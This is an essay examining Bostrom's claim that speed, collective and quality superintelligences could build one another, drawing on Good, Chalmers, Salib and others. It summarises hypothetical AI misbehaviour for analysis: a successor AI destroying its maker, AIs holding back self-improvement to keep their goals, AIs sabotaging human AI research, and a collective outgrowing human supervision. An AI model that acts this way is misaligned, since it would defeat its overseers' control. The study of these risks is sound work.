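# Whether superintelligent systems could build one another, and faster than humans could

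## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general kinds of thinking. The word usually refers to a future AI system, but a computer model of a human brain could also qualify, as could a society far larger or better organised than any that exists. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In its third chapter, he distinguishes three forms: minds much faster than human minds, systems made of very many minds, and minds that are qualitatively smarter than human minds.

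On page 58 of the first edition, Bostrom claims that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, and could do so sooner than humans, starting from where they are now, could build even one. He considers the three forms equivalent in this important respect, despite their differences. The claim takes up a single paragraph, but it belongs to a debate that goes back at least to the early 1960s about whether machines that do intellectual work would design better machines.

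### Three forms

A *speed superintelligence* can do all the intellectual work a human can, but orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to do that brain's intellectual work. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in just under nine hours. It would count as a speed superintelligence even if a sufficiently patient human could have had all the same ideas. Bostrom adds in a note that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over so many subjective years, and that with a fixed number of neurons it would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned.

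A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current thinking system, including human organisations. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary planet called MegaEarth, which has Earth's communication technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 such people alive at the same time.

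Adding researchers may not increase output at that rate. Phil Goetz raised this objection in a comment on the 2014 reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, which introduced Bostrom's chapter for online discussion. In four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He roughly guessed that the number of scientists rose about as much, which would mean total output barely changed. Goetz blamed the way science is organised. Other readers answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that could separate the two explanations. The difference matters because bad organisation would hold back MegaEarth in particular, while a shortage of easy discoveries would also hold back a fast or clever mind.

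A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. No example exists, so Bostrom explains the idea by comparing existing minds. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees remain far behind people even after intensive training, so something in the architecture of the human brain must account for much of the gap. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune, which suggests that particular talents need particular circuitry, so there may be talents that no human has. A mind with one extra talent, as useful to it as complex language is to people, would be a quality superintelligence.

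These definitions set very different thresholds. A single emulation running at ten thousand times human speed counts as a speed superintelligence, though it does only about as much thinking in a year as ten thousand people, fewer than many large companies employ. A collective superintelligence has to outperform every existing organisation. One participant in the 2014 discussion objected that a threshold that changes with the kind of system can hardly play an interesting role in an argument. At the least, "each form" covers a wide range of systems, so a claim about what each form could build may be true of the most capable systems but not the least capable.

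### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the forms by their reach, a word the book doesn't formally define. A system's *direct reach* covers the tasks it can do without first building or becoming a more capable system. Its *indirect reach* covers everything it can eventually get done, including by taking those steps. For example, multiplying two numbers of a thousand digits each in a second is outside human direct reach, but it was always within human indirect reach because people were able to build computers.

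Bostrom doubts that the forms of superintelligence can be definitively ranked by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how clever the clever one is. Other things being equal, a fast mind is suited to long chains of steps that must be done in order, while a group of many minds is suited to tasks that can be split up and worked on in parallel, or that need many skills and points of view.

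Bostrom calls quality superintelligence the most capable form "in some vague sense". He suspects that some problems would defeat a crowd of ordinary humans of any size, unless the crowd first made itself more intelligent. The parts of such a problem may depend on one another so heavily that no one can check a partial solution by itself, or the solution may need concepts too deep for people to find or use. As an example, he says that one genius could write *In Search of Lost Time*, but he doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal.

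*Superintelligence 5* proposes a firmer ordering of two of the forms, in which a speed superintelligence should be able to do anything a comparable group can. A group helps only with tasks that can be split up, it loses effort to communication, and none of its members gets any faster. The obvious exception is the variety of knowledge and approaches within a group, but the post replies that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. That reply assumes the mind can drop its habits between attempts, which an emulation of one particular person may not be able to do.

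Indirect reach can also make comparisons with humans trivial. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. But humans could in principle match ASI at anything by first inventing ASI and then giving it the task. To rule this out, the report limits the humans in the comparison to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts with ten years and the technology of 2010. This defines superintelligence by something close to direct reach and excludes the indirect route on which Bostrom's claim depends.

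### What the paragraph on page 58 claims

Bostrom's paragraph makes four separate statements:

1. Each form of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the others.
2. The indirect reaches of the three forms are "therefore equal".
3. Humans belong to the same class, provided that they can eventually create some form of superintelligence.
4. Any of the forms could create the others more quickly than humans could create any form "from our present starting point".

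Mutual construction is the opening claim that each form of superintelligence could build the others. It would be false if one of the forms were impossible or lacked something it needed to make another. Bostrom infers from it that the forms have equal reach, but he leaves some necessary conditions unstated, such as the builder being able to use the new system for its own tasks.

Including humans in the class, even conditionally, makes equal reach much less interesting, because it doesn't distinguish superintelligences from people if both can eventually do the same things. On Bostrom's account, the difference is how long they take. The comparison of speeds therefore has most of the practical importance. It is also the hardest of the four statements to assess, because the answer depends on what a "present starting point" includes and who starts from it.

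Bostrom gives no separate argument for any of this. The section opens by asserting mutual construction and then turns to its consequences, so a defender has to gather support from elsewhere in the book. Two pages earlier, Bostrom suggests that the people of MegaEarth could improve their communication and coordination until the collective became one unified mind, and so a quality superintelligence. More support comes from the list of ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, which follows the discussion of reach and is reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Software is easy to copy, so a fast digital mind could fill the available hardware with duplicates that share its goals, and become a collective. Software is also easy to edit, so an experimenter could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or make them more excitable,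 and see what happened. This offers a rough route from a fast mind to a cleverer one.

Bostrom drew up that list to show how far machines could surpass brains, and it supports mutual construction only for minds that already run on computers. A MegaEarth of biological people would have none of these advantages until it had built digital minds by other means. Even the first emulations would lack some of them. Bostrom notes that they could not swap memories directly, because that requires a standard format for storing memories.

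### Building another form and improving oneself

Much of the claim's plausibility comes from an older argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He reasoned, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is one of those activities. The machine could therefore design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

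Good's conclusion is that machines would improve, but it doesn't specify what form the improvement would take. A series of machines, each twice as fast as the last, would fit his conclusion even if none of them was qualitatively smarter. Bostrom's claim requires builders that can create a form of superintelligence different from their own. A builder might do that without improving itself, as when an emulation designs a quality superintelligence.

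Good also starts from a stronger premise. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than every human at designing machines, while a speed superintelligence is only faster. Applying Good's argument to a speed superintelligence therefore requires showing that human-level design work, done quickly enough, leads to a better kind of mind.

Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), combines designing a new machine with self-improvement. Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educating it, teaching it how it is constructed and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He added that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and that the remedy would be to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. The same worry applies to Bostrom's statements,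 which concern what a superintelligence could build but leave open what it would choose to build. Bostrom treats the distinction between building another system and self-improvement as partly a matter of how systems are counted. In an endnote, he counts two systems that are good at enhancing each other as parts of one larger system.

The nearest current relative of Bostrom's claim is a remark by Genewein and colleagues about four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence:

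- scaling up computation, models and training data;
- shifts of paradigm, meaning new kinds of algorithm or architecture;
- organising many AI agents into groups that are more capable than their members;
- recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

Genewein and colleagues write that progress on one path may boost progress on the others, so that gains could compound instead of adding up. They do not say that every path leads to every other, and they do not compare the pace with how long humans would take. They also allow that recursive improvement might fizzle out. Unlike Bostrom's claim, theirs can be examined before anyone has finished building a superintelligence, because the paths could help one another well before any of them reaches its end. They observe that today's systems already speed up AI research to some degree, for instance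 by making coding faster.

### Why the order of arrival matters

If Bostrom is right, the first form of superintelligence to arrive does not limit which forms can follow. Suppose the first is a large collective of AI systems, each about as clever as a person. People might try to supervise it by reading its members' messages and checking their work piece by piece. But the collective could go on to build a mind whose reasoning nobody could follow, so this supervision would at best work for a time. That time might be short if the collective can build such a mind faster than humans could, although "faster than humans" could still mean decades.

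Bostrom considers a case of this kind later in the book. If brain emulation comes first, those who have it could start a new technology race. The race would reduce the chances of solving the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence to its makers' intentions) before a second transition to more advanced AI.

Bostrom also argues that the route to the first superintelligence could greatly affect the outcome, even if the final capabilities were the same, because it may affect how much control humans keep.

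The first superintelligence is unlikely to fit only one of these types. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and companies run many copies of them in parallel, so they already combine speed with numbers. Genewein and colleagues avoid drawing a precise line between individuals and collectives, and allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Bostrom concedes in a note that the distinction between speed and quality is also blurred in AI systems not modelled on the brain.

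The forms are hard to separate. For example, Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. That proof might have required a better kind of mind, or only a great deal of fast, parallel work. The same difficulty will arise whenever a mixed system helps design its successor, because an observer who sees only the successor cannot tell which of the builder's advantages made it better.

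## What indirect reach is and when two systems share it

Bostrom infers that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach because each could build the others. The inference is valid, and its proof is short once the terms are defined exactly, but it relies on assumptions that real builders may not meet.

### The proof

D(X) is the set of tasks that a system X can do directly, and X → Y means that X can build Y. X can *reach* Y if a chain of such steps leads from X to Y, as in X → Z → Y. A chain may have no steps, so every system reaches itself. The indirect reach of X, written I(X), is the union of D(Y) over every Y that X can reach, so it contains every task that X or any system it can reach can do directly.

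If X can build Y, then everything in I(Y) is also in I(X). For any task in I(Y), a chain leads from Y to some system Z that can do the task directly. Adding the step X → Y to the front of that chain gives a chain from X to Z, so the task is also in I(X). If Y can also build X, the same argument shows that everything in I(X) is in I(Y), so I(X) = I(Y).

*Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group post on a later chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that an AI with strong research skills might build the social skills it lacked. Suppose a "researcher" can directly do only one thing, design AI systems, and it builds a "persuader" that can only win people over. Persuasion is now within the researcher's indirect reach. The persuader can't design anything, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that a superhuman manipulator could get human AI researchers to help. If the persuader talks them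 into building another "researcher", each system can build the other, and the indirect reach of both consists of designing AI systems and winning people over. Without human AI researchers, the persuader would be limited to persuasion, so what a system can build depends partly on who else is around.

None of the three forms has to build both of the others directly. It is enough that a fast mind can build a crowd, the crowd can build a clever mind, and the clever mind can build a fast mind. The table gives each system one task that the others can't do directly and shows what happens if one link is missing.

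| System | Task it can do directly | Indirect reach with all three links | Indirect reach if the crowd cannot build the clever mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast mind | Follow an argument of a million dependent steps in a day | All three tasks | The argument and the records |
| Crowd | Review ten million medical records in a day | All three tasks | The records |
| Clever mind | Devise a theory too deep for any human | All three tasks | All three tasks |

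Without that link, the clever mind has the greatest reach and the crowd has the least. So Bostrom's claim that the systems have equal indirect reach depends heavily on whether minds of roughly human quality can design a better kind of mind.

### Where the proof can fail

The proof joins chains of building end to end, which works only if the builder has enough left after one step to begin the next. Suppose a fast mind has money for one large project. It could pay for a crowd, and a crowd with the same budget could train a clever mind. But once the fast mind has paid for the crowd, no money is left to train the clever mind, so the chain fails even though each step is possible on its own.

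One way to fix the proof is to count a system together with its resources, so that a crowd with money is a different builder from the same crowd without it. Mutual construction then becomes a stronger claim, because the chain from X has to lead back to a system as well supplied as X was at the start. That may happen if the new systems earn more than they cost. Even then, indirect reach only covers tasks considered separately. A system that could get any one of them done may not be able to get them all done, since money spent on one is unavailable for another.

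Another participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that an AI that changed its own architecture might lose its knowledge and have to relearn everything. It would then make sense for the AI to learn only what it needed to improve itself until it had settled on a design. An AI that kept a working copy of its old self would avoid the loss, but it would need enough hardware to run both.

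A different problem is that Bostrom's claim is about forms of superintelligence, while the proof is about particular systems. Suppose a mind running at a million times human speed can build a clever mind that only just counts as a quality superintelligence. This clever mind can build a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which can build another barely qualifying clever mind, and the systems built after that are no stronger. Every system here can build one of the other form. But none of the later systems can get back to a million times human speed, so tasks that need that speed are within the first mind's reach and outside theirs. For two systems to have equal reach, each must be able to build a system at least as strong as the other.

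The definition of I(X) also sets no deadline. If a crowd needs thirty years to build a clever mind, the tasks that mind can do are within the crowd's indirect reach, but the crowd can't use it to fight an epidemic this winter. Long chains leave more time for accidents and for rivals to interfere.

Bostrom assumes these obstacles away when he places the settlement of much of the universe within humanity's indirect reach. *Superintelligence 8* explains that he asks what a "wise singleton" with a given set of abilities could do. Such an agent is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. For this agent, present human abilities are enough. Humanity is not that patient or united, and a superintelligence may not be either.

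### Successors with goals of their own

A builder can use a new system's abilities only if the new system works for the builder. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector begins to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it, the collector destroys the maker. Collecting steel was in the paperclip AI's indirect reach as defined above, but building the collector left the paperclip AI unable even to make paperclips.

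Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard argument that AI is dangerous to people: very capable systems could have almost any goals, most goals give them reason to gain power and protect themselves, and it is hard to give them the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem). He argues that this reasoning applies equally to an AI that might build a better AI. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

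Giving a successor the same goal as its builder does not always prevent conflict between them. If the paperclip AI's goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same kind of goal will compete with it for metal. The builder could instead connect both systems to a single objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training. Salib thinks this would fail too, because AIs often learn to pursue things that were only correlated with a high score.

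In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual environment with more chests than keys. Each chest used up a key. They then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained with the same scores might come to value casting it. The first AI would then regard the second as a failure. To pass on its own values, the first AI would have to find them among billions of parameters, and people don't know how to do that either.

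The several routes to self-improvement that Salib discusses match Bostrom's forms fairly well. Training a new model, or retraining the old one, is the most likely route to a better kind of mind and carries the full risk. Making millions of exact copies would produce a collective. The copies would start with identical goals, but a goal that refers to its owner, such as maximising the metal that "I" bend, would make them competitors. Large organisations also often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals.

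Salib considers faster hardware the safest route. Even so, the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and a brain emulation running at very high speed would probably become very different from the person it copied. If Salib is right, the three forms face different risks, because a clever mind takes a fairly small risk by making itself faster, while a fast mind takes a large one by building a clever mind.

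Whether a particular AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the result. Salib expects AIs to see the danger first and to solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that aligned AIs are a rare kind of capable AI, so a search for one would probably turn up many unaligned ones first.

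An AI with its abilities in this order would stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment came first, an AI could improve itself immediately without risk. He thinks this would also be good for people, since they can already improve AI and would presumably soon solve alignment if it were easier. In a Lawfare podcast, he said only that the danger from recursive self-improvement is "somewhat lower" if the ability to see the risk emerges first.

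The economist Joshua Gans had earlier built formal models of whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in accumulating power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib's argument depends on neither assumption, but it does depend on alignment being about as hard for AIs as for people.

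Some readers of a shorter version that Salib posted on a forum rejected that. One replied that getting faster and running on more processors hardly raises an alignment problem. The same reader added that an AI might find better algorithms and prove they were safe for its own goals, and that this would be easier if the goals were simple. The point about processors seems right, and Salib comes close to granting it when he calls faster hardware low-risk. The point about proofs is weaker for AIs trained as today's are, because an AI can hardly prove that a change preserves its goals if it can't say precisely what they are.

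Another reader asked why an AI would need to create a separate competitor when it could alter itself. Salib answered that the altered AI might have different goals and would then want to keep them. The original might be able to stop just before its goals changed, but probably only if it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that greater ability is useful but doubts that the more capable system would keep the original goal. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how reliably an AI could pass on its goals.

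Even if most AIs held back, a few that cared little about keeping their present goals might go ahead, and the others might then feel forced to follow. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such an arms race more easily than people can. They might inspect one another's code or, if they are copies, predict one another's behavior, and at first there would be very few of them. He also suggests they might sabotage human research to stop people from building better AIs. All this requires nearly every capable AI to cooperate, which becomes harder as their number grows.

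People can also tell AIs to do the work. Salib sets aside systems that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. When he first posted the paper in May 2023, his main example of a current AI was GPT-4, which he judged not yet very good at machine learning research. AI systems now speed up that research at people's request, so a more capable successor can arrive without any AI choosing to build one for its own purposes.

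Bostrom's claim is about what superintelligences could do, so an AI that declines to build a successor isn't a counterexample. But the difficulty of alignment does limit what they could do. If a fast mind can build a clever mind but can't make it cooperate, it can't rely on the clever mind to do its tasks. It might still get some of them done, such as finding a proof that it can check, if it can keep the clever mind contained. If alignment is hard but possible, a fast mind with no deadline could solve it first, so the difficulty only delays the gain in reach. Much of the gain never comes if alignment is impossible for the builder and for everything it can safely build.

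A longer chain makes the problem worse. A fast mind might build a clever mind that works for it, and the clever mind might build an even cleverer one. The fast mind benefits from the third mind only if both steps preserve its goals.

### Why humans need a different premise

Bostrom puts humans in the same class as the three forms of superintelligence if humans can eventually create some form of it. For humans and that superintelligence to be able to build each other, it would also have to be able to build humans, but the two can have equal indirect reach even if it can't.

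Let H be humanity and S a superintelligence that humans can build and that works for them. Then everything in I(S) is in I(H), by the first half of the proof. Now suppose that S can do everything humans can do, including building things. Then S could build any system that humans could build as the first step of a chain. Every chain that starts from H therefore has a counterpart that starts from S, so everything in I(H) is in I(S). I(H) and I(S) are therefore equal, whether or not S could make a human being.

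Bostrom's definitions don't quite guarantee this premise. He defines a superintelligence as outperforming people in many very general kinds of thinking, but not necessarily all. In a note on speed superintelligence, he says a very fast system would still count if it could do everything any human could except dance a mazurka. With a gap like that, the equality fails unless S can build something that fills it. Humans also do much of their building with their hands, so S would need robots or people willing to work for it.

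Bostrom suggests in another note that equal reach is a very weak condition if there is no time limit. He observes that an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. By the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can, so the person could too. If a superintelligence can run as a program, the person could work through that program by hand and arrive at the same answers.

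Bostrom thinks a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to do this, and perhaps even an unusually gifted and docile chimpanzee could. He doesn't conclude that either could discover general relativity in practice.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion cited estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^19 operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of an emulated brain's thinking at the lower figure, and more than twenty times the present age of the universe at the higher one.

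Participants in that discussion also disagreed about whether the comparison works. Some doubted that people are accurate enough. One, who had emulated a Turing machine in a class, expected even a massive team to struggle. Another replied that even if people got each step wrong 5% of the time, they could arrange the computation to tolerate the errors.

A more serious objection is that following a procedure is different from finding one. A monkey with an enormously fast computer might want unlimited bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. Unlimited time partly answers this objection, because someone who wants a proof of a theorem can check every possible proof in order of length and will eventually find one if it exists. But this method doesn't work for problems where the searcher couldn't recognise a good answer, and finding an answer doesn't guarantee that the searcher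 can carry it out in the world.

The comparison also led one participant to ask whether a quality superintelligence is just a very fast system. Someone replied that more speed shortens every task by the same proportion, while better quality can suddenly cut the time for a particular task, as when someone discovers a much better algorithm. Either way, the two kinds of mind differ in how long they take to do things, which I(X) does not account for.

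### Reach within a time limit

A more useful measure is reach within a time limit. Let I(X, T) be the set of tasks that X can complete within a time T, including any time spent building, when it starts with a stated set of knowledge, tools, hardware and money. With unlimited time, a person could run a superintelligent program by hand, but they could not do so within any T of practical interest.

Genewein and colleagues set a limit of this kind in their definition of superintelligence, where the human experts have ten years and the technology of 2010. They wanted a fixed standard because better technology and education keep making people more capable. The experts work on a single problem, in groups about the size of a research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence must reliably outperform them and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

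Both the ten-year limit and the starting date matter. With a century, the experts might build a superintelligence and give it the problem. They might also do so within ten years, starting from the technology of 2026, since Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI could be less than a decade away and don't rule out rapid progress after that. So the same group of people can fall inside or outside the definition's human standard, depending on when the ten years begin.

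Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition without a time limit, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar, because people might use AI to extend their own abilities and continue to contribute even to systems that meet the time-limited definition. Genewein and colleagues prefer the time-limited definition because they worry that the alternative suggests humans would be obsolete, when the system would still need people to produce results they find worthwhile.

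Under a time limit, two systems that can build each other may not have equal reach, but each can match the other after a delay. Suppose X needs a time *a* to build Y, and Y then starts with resources at least as good as those in the comparison. By time T, X can get done anything Y could have done in T − *a*, so I(Y, T − *a*) is contained in I(X, T). Likewise, if Y needs a time *b* to build X, then I(X, T − *b*) is contained in I(Y, T).

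For example, if two systems each need two years to build the other, then in ten years each can do whatever the other could do in eight. In one year, neither has time to build the other, so being able to do so adds nothing to what either can do. Bostrom's comparison of speeds is the claim that one form of superintelligence would need less time to build another than humans need to build their first.

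## Whether a human-level designer could build a better kind of mind

A speed superintelligence can do all the intellectual work that a human can, and do it faster, but it may not do any of it better. If no human-quality mind could ever design a better kind of mind, a fast one would fail too. The step from fast minds to clever ones is therefore the weakest part of the case that superintelligent systems could build one another, and it depends largely on what people are capable of designing.

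Bostrom includes humans in the class if they can eventually create some form of superintelligence. But people might meet that condition by emulating a brain on fast hardware, even if neither they nor the emulation could design a cleverer mind.

### Thresholds that people might not have passed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised the doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He calls a human-like mind on fast hardware "weakly superhuman" and thinks a "strongly superhuman" mind would be profoundly different. In an aside, he allows that the fast dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. But the dog couldn't do the rewiring itself, however fast its mind ran. If a quality superintelligence is to people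 as people are to dogs, a fast human mind might be just as unable to build one.

The comparison has a weakness, because dogs make no progress towards designing minds and speeding them up would not change that. People have made some progress, so a faster person would at least make the same progress sooner. That progress could still stop short of a better kind of mind, but Vinge had little doubt that people who could make a machine equal to a human could soon make more intelligent ones. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed, it would do more than 57,000 years of thinking in three weeks.

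The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more general version of the worry in a 1989 article on the mind–body problem. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to the physics of electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to the theory that explains how brains produce consciousness, even though the theory involves nothing supernatural. If people were also closed to the theory of better minds, extra speed wouldn't help, because a fast human would form concepts in the same way as a slow one. McGinn's argument doesn't show that people are closed to that theory, because it concerns consciousness, and a quality superintelligence only has to think well enough to get things done.

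John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, concluded in lectures in the late 1940s that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Automata below it can build only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce and even build more complicated ones. He observed that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus equipment for reading the description and carrying it out, so one would expect the builder to be more complicated than anything it builds. Yet living things reproduce, and some have descendants more complicated than themselves.

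He also described how an automaton of the second kind could work. It has a part A that builds whatever a description specifies, a part B that copies descriptions, and a part C that controls the other two. If someone gives this machine a description of A, B and C, it builds a duplicate of itself and gives the duplicate a copy of the description. If the description also includes a device D, it builds a machine with D added, which is more complicated than the original.

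This construction shows that a builder can make something more complicated than itself, which removes one reason for pessimism. But someone has to write D into the description, or a random change has to put it there, as happens in evolution. People can already build extremely complicated machines from descriptions, so the hard part would be finding a description of a better mind.

### Chalmers's case that people are past the threshold

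The philosopher David Chalmers set out the opposing case step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system about as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A fast mind of human quality would have to take the step from AI to AI+.

Chalmers supports this step by appealing to *extendible methods*, which are ways of producing intelligence that can easily be improved to produce more intelligence. Machine learning is probably extendible, because once someone has trained a human-level AI, others can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The same applies to artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies a population of programs and keeps the best. Having children produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting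 better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent.

Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. This matters for Bostrom's claim because his simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation, and the method that produced it would not produce minds of higher than human quality. Chalmers expects emulations to help people find another method. Fast emulations, or large groups of them, could do the research, and experimenters could modify emulated brains or study them to learn how thinking works.

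The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain is 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

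This thesis gives a fast mind no advantage at first, because Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. A human-quality mind running a million times faster therefore begins with human design ability. It must produce something more intelligent than itself before gains in intelligence can lead to further gains.

Chalmers finds it implausible that people could create minds as intelligent as their own but none better, since the limit would happen to fall exactly at the human level. This argument works well against the idea that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, because there is no reason evolution would have stopped at the maximum. It is weaker against the idea that no designer can design a mind better than its own, because that rule would put every designer's limit at its own level, and the human case would be no coincidence. A sceptic would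 still have to argue for the rule, and evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it produced human minds without having a mind.

Chalmers also observes that small differences in design ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers offers this in support of the proportionality thesis, but it also suggests that the benefit of making a mind faster depends greatly on whose mind it is. A fast copy of an average person might never make progress on a problem that a fast copy of Turing could solve.

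Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, in a paper also called *The Singularity*. He was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on it. He also relayed a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at all teaching, including teaching teachers, so superteachers would train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion".

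Chalmers points out that nobody knows how to train a superteacher by extending ordinary training. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the brain's limits may cause diminishing returns. AI designers are in a better position because they can change the architecture and size of the system, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain. An emulation would share the designers' advantage if it could edit copies of itself, but not if it could only study harder.

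### Which ability has to grow

All this treats intelligence as a single quantity. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor objects that Bostrom uses the word in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do; a general mental power that one number can measure, much like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

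Fodor argues that the case for an intelligence explosion switches between the first two senses of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the first sense when he infers that a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI, because that is one of the tasks people do, and the second when he infers that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. But if intelligence is a collection of many skills, there may be no single quantity that grows. And if it is a general power, a machine could have a lot of it and do very well on IQ tests, yet still be useless at building AI.

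One reader of the post replied that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and that an AI could improve several quantities at once. The philosopher David Thorstad begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by requiring any singularity hypothesis to specify which quantity is supposed to grow.

Chalmers had already restated his argument without the word "intelligence". Let G(x) measure some ability of a system x, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. The argument requires two conditions. First, G′ must be greater than G for humans, meaning that people can create a system better than themselves at that ability. Second, among the systems that follow, any increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in G′. If the first new system has δ times the human level of G, where δ is greater than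 1, the *n*th can have at least δⁿ times the human level.

If abilities that people care about, such as doing science, rise with G, then they grow too. It is even enough for G to rise with the ability to *create* systems that are good at science. Chalmers stresses that it is a real question which abilities are connected to G in this way.

The first condition restates the threshold so that someone could check it for one ability at a time. People have already passed it for the game of Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional whom none of its makers could have beaten themselves. Skill at Go doesn't help anyone build better Go programs, so passing the threshold there didn't start an intelligence explosion. Passing it for programming might, because programming skill could help in building better programs.

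Fodor's objection is weaker against mutual construction than against an intelligence explosion. By definition, a speed superintelligence can design AI as well as people can, and it needs to succeed only once, not improve exponentially. By Bostrom's account, a mind with one new talent as useful as language would be enough. But if intelligence is many separate skills, the fast mind may have to solve many separate design problems and get the balance between the skills right, so building a smarter mind could take much longer than it sounds.

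### Whether there is any better kind of mind to build

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks humans passed the only threshold that matters long ago, when they became *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone could understand. The online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper already do. He thinks that claiming any other obstacle amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

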